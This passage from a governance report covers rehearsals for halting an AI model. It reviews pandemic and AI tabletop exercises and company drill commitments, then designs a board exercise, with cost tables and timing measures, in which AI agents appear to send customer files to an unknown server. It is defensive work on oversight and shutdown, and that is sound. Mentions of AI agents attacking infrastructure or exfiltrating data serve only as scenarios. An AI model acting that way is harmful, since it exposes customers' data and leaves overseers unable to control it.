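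Tatel found that people who had a few chances to use a skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. Short, frequent drills may therefore preserve more skill than one long annual exercise, although the studies behind this result were not designed to compare the two.

### What happened to the findings of Exercise Cygnus?

An exercise can identify the right problems and still change little. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. It involved more than 950 people, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The exercise report, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), found that the country's command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe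 pandemic.

The report listed 22 lessons. The government said in *About Exercise Cygnus* that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and that action on each had been "taken forward", a phrase that can describe work that has barely begun. In June 2020, officials analysed which lessons had been completed, and the Inquiry also published that analysis. The Inquiry heard that only eight of the 22 were complete by then, more than three years after the exercise and several months into the Covid-19 pandemic. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning.

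Peters writes in *Lloyd*, a report for the local government magazine The MJ, that the Inquiry heard that the lessons were kept secret from local government, although councils would have to deliver much of any response.

The work produced useful results, including a draft pandemic flu bill that officials adapted in 2020, but finishing the list would not have prepared Britain fully for Covid-19. According to the ministerial statement, Cygnus wasn't designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. Its scenario assumed that the disease was already spreading widely, so ministers didn't practise deciding whether to try to stop it. An AI company could make the same mistake by rehearsing how to carry out a shutdown but not the decision to order one.

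In 2024 the Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. The UK Government (2025) was still reporting progress on both recommendations the following June. The government held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn, nine years after Cygnus. Incomplete follow-up is common elsewhere. Ledbury and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, and only 13 reported any action that organisers had taken or planned as a result.

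### Exercises about AI

Most published AI exercises have been about international rivalry or national emergencies. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers began running in 2020, players lead governments and technology companies as AI advances over several years. Its organisers drew on 43 games, with participants from government, industry and universities, for a 2024 paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They reported that races between players were destabilising and that cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. These are their impressions from running the games, and they didn't test whether players made better decisions at work afterwards.

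The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a similar game in which some players play the AI systems. About 25 of its sessions informed *AI 2027*, the group's widely read scenario of how AI might develop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. In one scenario, AI agents attack infrastructure, and the players struggle to choose a response because they don't know who or what controls the agents. Such games can uncover possibilities that planners had overlooked, but they don't test whether a particular company can reach its directors on a Friday evening.

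The exercises that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held in 2024 were closer to a company's needs. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry met in Virginia to work through a cyberattack on an AI system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise in San Francisco that September. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such attacks. But sharing is voluntary under the playbook, which doesn't cover how a board should decide whether to halt a model.

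Since then, specialists have called for exercises more often than they have reported running them. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers regularly practise their escalation procedures. In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, written for an American association of company directors, Brown (2026) says that boards often rehearse for cyberattacks and wrongly assume AI incidents will look the same. He wants exercises to test when staff alert the board, how its committees decide and whether they keep adequate records. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments agree in advance on the conditions for emergency decisions and invest in shutdown procedures. There seems to be no published account of a real board practising the decision whether to halt its own company's model.

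### Did the companies keep their promises to practise?

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised exercises of this kind. OpenAI's 2023 framework put its Preparedness team in charge of "safety drills" and its Safety Advisory Group in charge of a fast-track process for emergencies. The advisory group was to call for drills at least once a year, so that staff would build "muscle memory" and know how to resist commercial pressure. The 2025 version kept a fast track for urgent risks but dropped the drills.

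Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised exercises in pausing training when a model reached a threshold, responding to the theft of model weights, and dealing with a severe jailbreak of a released model. The jailbreak exercise included restricting customers' access if nothing else would work. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so its directors should ask whether the company still runs these exercises and when it held the last one.

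Neither company appears to have published the results of such a drill, including who took part, how long the group needed to decide and what changed afterwards. They may have held some privately, and they would have good reasons not to publish weaknesses that attackers could use, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. OpenAI's simulated attacks test its monitoring, but the shutdown failed in September.

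### A 90-minute exercise for a board

Larkfield can combine the three kinds of rehearsal in one session. It begins with an unannounced call-out, moves to a timed discussion, and ends with engineers halting a test copy of the product. Directors know only that the exercise will fall on one of the next four Fridays. An outside facilitator runs it, and the chief executive has secretly agreed not to answer the phone.

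The exercise uses the playbook page on agents that send files to unexpected places. Larkfield's duty executive could decide alone, but asks the board committee to take over because withdrawing the model would affect hospitals. As before, any one of the committee's three directors can act.

| Minute | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 5 p.m. on Friday, a page marked "exercise" asks the committee to join a call | The contact list and the emergency channel |
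| 5 | A briefing arrives. Agents in three customers' accounts have sent files to an unfamiliar server. Staff have blocked those accounts and think there is a 5 per cent chance that a wider theft is under way | Whether anyone asks what the 5 per cent is based on |
| 10 | The chief executive doesn't answer | Whether the directors know that they can decide without one |
| 15 | The head of security says thieves have used this server before; the head of product says it belongs to a backup service | Whether the directors notice that both have read the same log |
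| 25 | An official phones, asks Larkfield to withdraw the model within 30 minutes and won't send any evidence in writing | Whether someone calls back to check who it is, and asks whether this is a request or a legal order |
| 32 | A hospital group says that the previous model no longer works with its software, so staff would have to sort urgent referrals by hand | Whether the directors look for a narrower measure |
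| 38 | New evidence arrives, in one of two versions | Whether the directors change their minds |
| 45 | The deadline passes. If nobody has decided, agent features go off for everyone except the hospitals | The default rule |
| 45–60 | Engineers and the cloud partner turn off agent features on test copies, whatever the directors decided | Whether the stop works |
| 60–90 | Debrief | |

The official's call draws on the US government's demand to Anthropic in June, and the earlier warning, which staff might explain away, draws on what happened at OpenAI over the summer.

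Each director also starts with a card containing one fact that the others don't have. One director might learn, for example, that a customer recently mentioned changing its backup supplier. The facilitator doesn't tell the directors to share these facts, because groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows, and the exercise should show whether this group will discuss them without being prompted.

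Before the session, the facilitator tosses a coin to choose the evidence for minute 38. In the real-attack version, one of the three customers has never heard of the backup service, and agents in four more accounts have begun sending files. Staff raise their estimate of the probability of a wider theft to 60 per cent. In the false-alarm version, all three customers, reached on phone numbers Larkfield already had, confirm that they started using the service that week. Staff lower their estimate to 0.5 per cent.

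Suppose a wider theft would do $1 million of harm an hour. Turning off agent features for everyone except the hospitals would cost $50,000 an hour and stop nearly all that harm.

| Evidence | Expected harm per hour if Larkfield does nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before minute 38 (5%) | $50,000 | Either; the two cost the same |
| Real attack (60%) | $600,000 | Turn off agent features |
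| False alarm (0.5%) | $5,000 | Keep the model running and restore the three accounts |

A committee that restricts the features at minute 20 has therefore not made a mistake, even if the coin later produces a false alarm, in which case it should lift the restriction promptly. Withdrawing the whole model, as the official asks, would cost $400,000 an hour and leave the hospital group without a working substitute. On these figures, withdrawal is the wrong choice in both versions unless the official has the power to order it.

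Including a false alarm keeps directors from learning that they can pass by always halting. A committee that always halted would still be right about half the time, so one correct decision is weak evidence of good judgement. Running two sessions, one where a halt is warranted and one with a false alarm, would show whether the committee can respond to evidence.

The facilitator should record measurements during the session instead of asking afterwards how well it went.

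| Measure | How to take it | Larkfield's target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to quorum | From the page until enough directors to act have joined: one for this committee, four for a full board of seven | 10 minutes |
| Time to decision | From the page until someone writes down a decision and reads it back | 45 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the order until the last test request fails, on Larkfield's servers and the partner's | 15 minutes |
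| Facts shared | How many of the three private facts the group heard before deciding | All three |
| Quality of the decision | Comparison with answers the facilitator sealed beforehand, based only on what directors knew at each point | A match |
| Overconfidence | Directors' earlier guess at the time to quorum, compared with the real time | Within 5 minutes |

The targets are judgements and should change as Larkfield gains experience. The partner will almost certainly miss the third target at first, because its last test took 52 minutes. If the partner hasn't finished when the debrief begins, the facilitator should leave the clock running where everyone can see it.

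### The debrief

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information and aimed to improve rather than judge. Larkfield's session can meet all four in half an hour.

For the first five minutes, everyone writes down what they believed at minute 30 and what they would have done. They should do this before the facilitator reveals which version was picked by coin toss, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. The facilitator then goes through the recorded times, and the group discusses the two or three moments where it lost the most time or missed a fact.

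The group spends the next ten minutes replaying the worst of those moments in a different way. *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, pooled surveys of 477 people who had taken part in joint emergency exercises. Participants rated how much they had learned at an average of 3.54 out of 5, and at 3.78 for a design that included seminars and let teams try different approaches to the same problem. The difference is modest and reflects only participants' opinions, but the replay takes just ten minutes.

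An outside facilitator is probably worth paying for. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples, totalling 53 participants or teams, had no facilitator. The stronger reason is that a junior engineer may find it easier to tell an outsider that the chair ignored a warning than to tell the chair.

The group should finish by choosing at most three repairs, each with a named owner, a deadline and a test of whether it worked. After Cygnus, officials could report that all 22 recommendations were under way because nobody had to show that any was finished. A repair should therefore be worded like "The partner turns off agent features within 15 minutes in the March drill" rather than "Improve coordination with the cloud partner", which would allow the same evasion.

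Regulators will want the results, but people share less information when they think someone is judging them. Larkfield could give its regulator the times, the three repairs and the results of the later tests, while keeping individual directors' answers private. Companies will soon design exercises to avoid finding faults if a regulator penalizes them for the faults they find.

### How often should each rehearsal take place?

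The exercise schedule for English hospitals is a useful starting point. According to Skryabina and colleagues, the National Health Service requires a communications exercise at least every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. An AI company should practise more often, because it changes its models and software much faster than a hospital changes its buildings.

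| Rehearsal | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop drill on a test copy | Every month, and after any major change to the software | A control that worked in spring may not work after an update, and the drill is short |
| Unannounced call-out | Every three months, at different hours | People change jobs, phones and holiday plans; it takes ten minutes |
| Stop drill with the cloud partner | Every three months | The partner changes its staff and systems without telling Larkfield |
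| 90-minute committee exercise | Every six months | People lose about half of their gains in accuracy in roughly that time, and two sessions allow for both versions |
| Half-day exercise with the regulator and largest customers | Every year | It is expensive to organise, but only the real organisations can show how they would behave |

The six-month interval is the least certain of these, because the research on forgetting concerns physical skills. If directors do as well after a year as they did after six months, Larkfield could safely hold fewer sessions. Larkfield should add a session whenever a new director joins the committee or the company releases a model that customers will use in a new way, such as in emergency care.

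The schedule would take each committee member about one working day a year. Most of that is the half-day exercise, which is the easiest part to cancel when everyone is busy but would be a mistake to drop. An afternoon with Anthropic's engineers could have shown US officials, months before June, that an order about foreign users would cut off everybody, leaving both sides time to agree on a narrower one.
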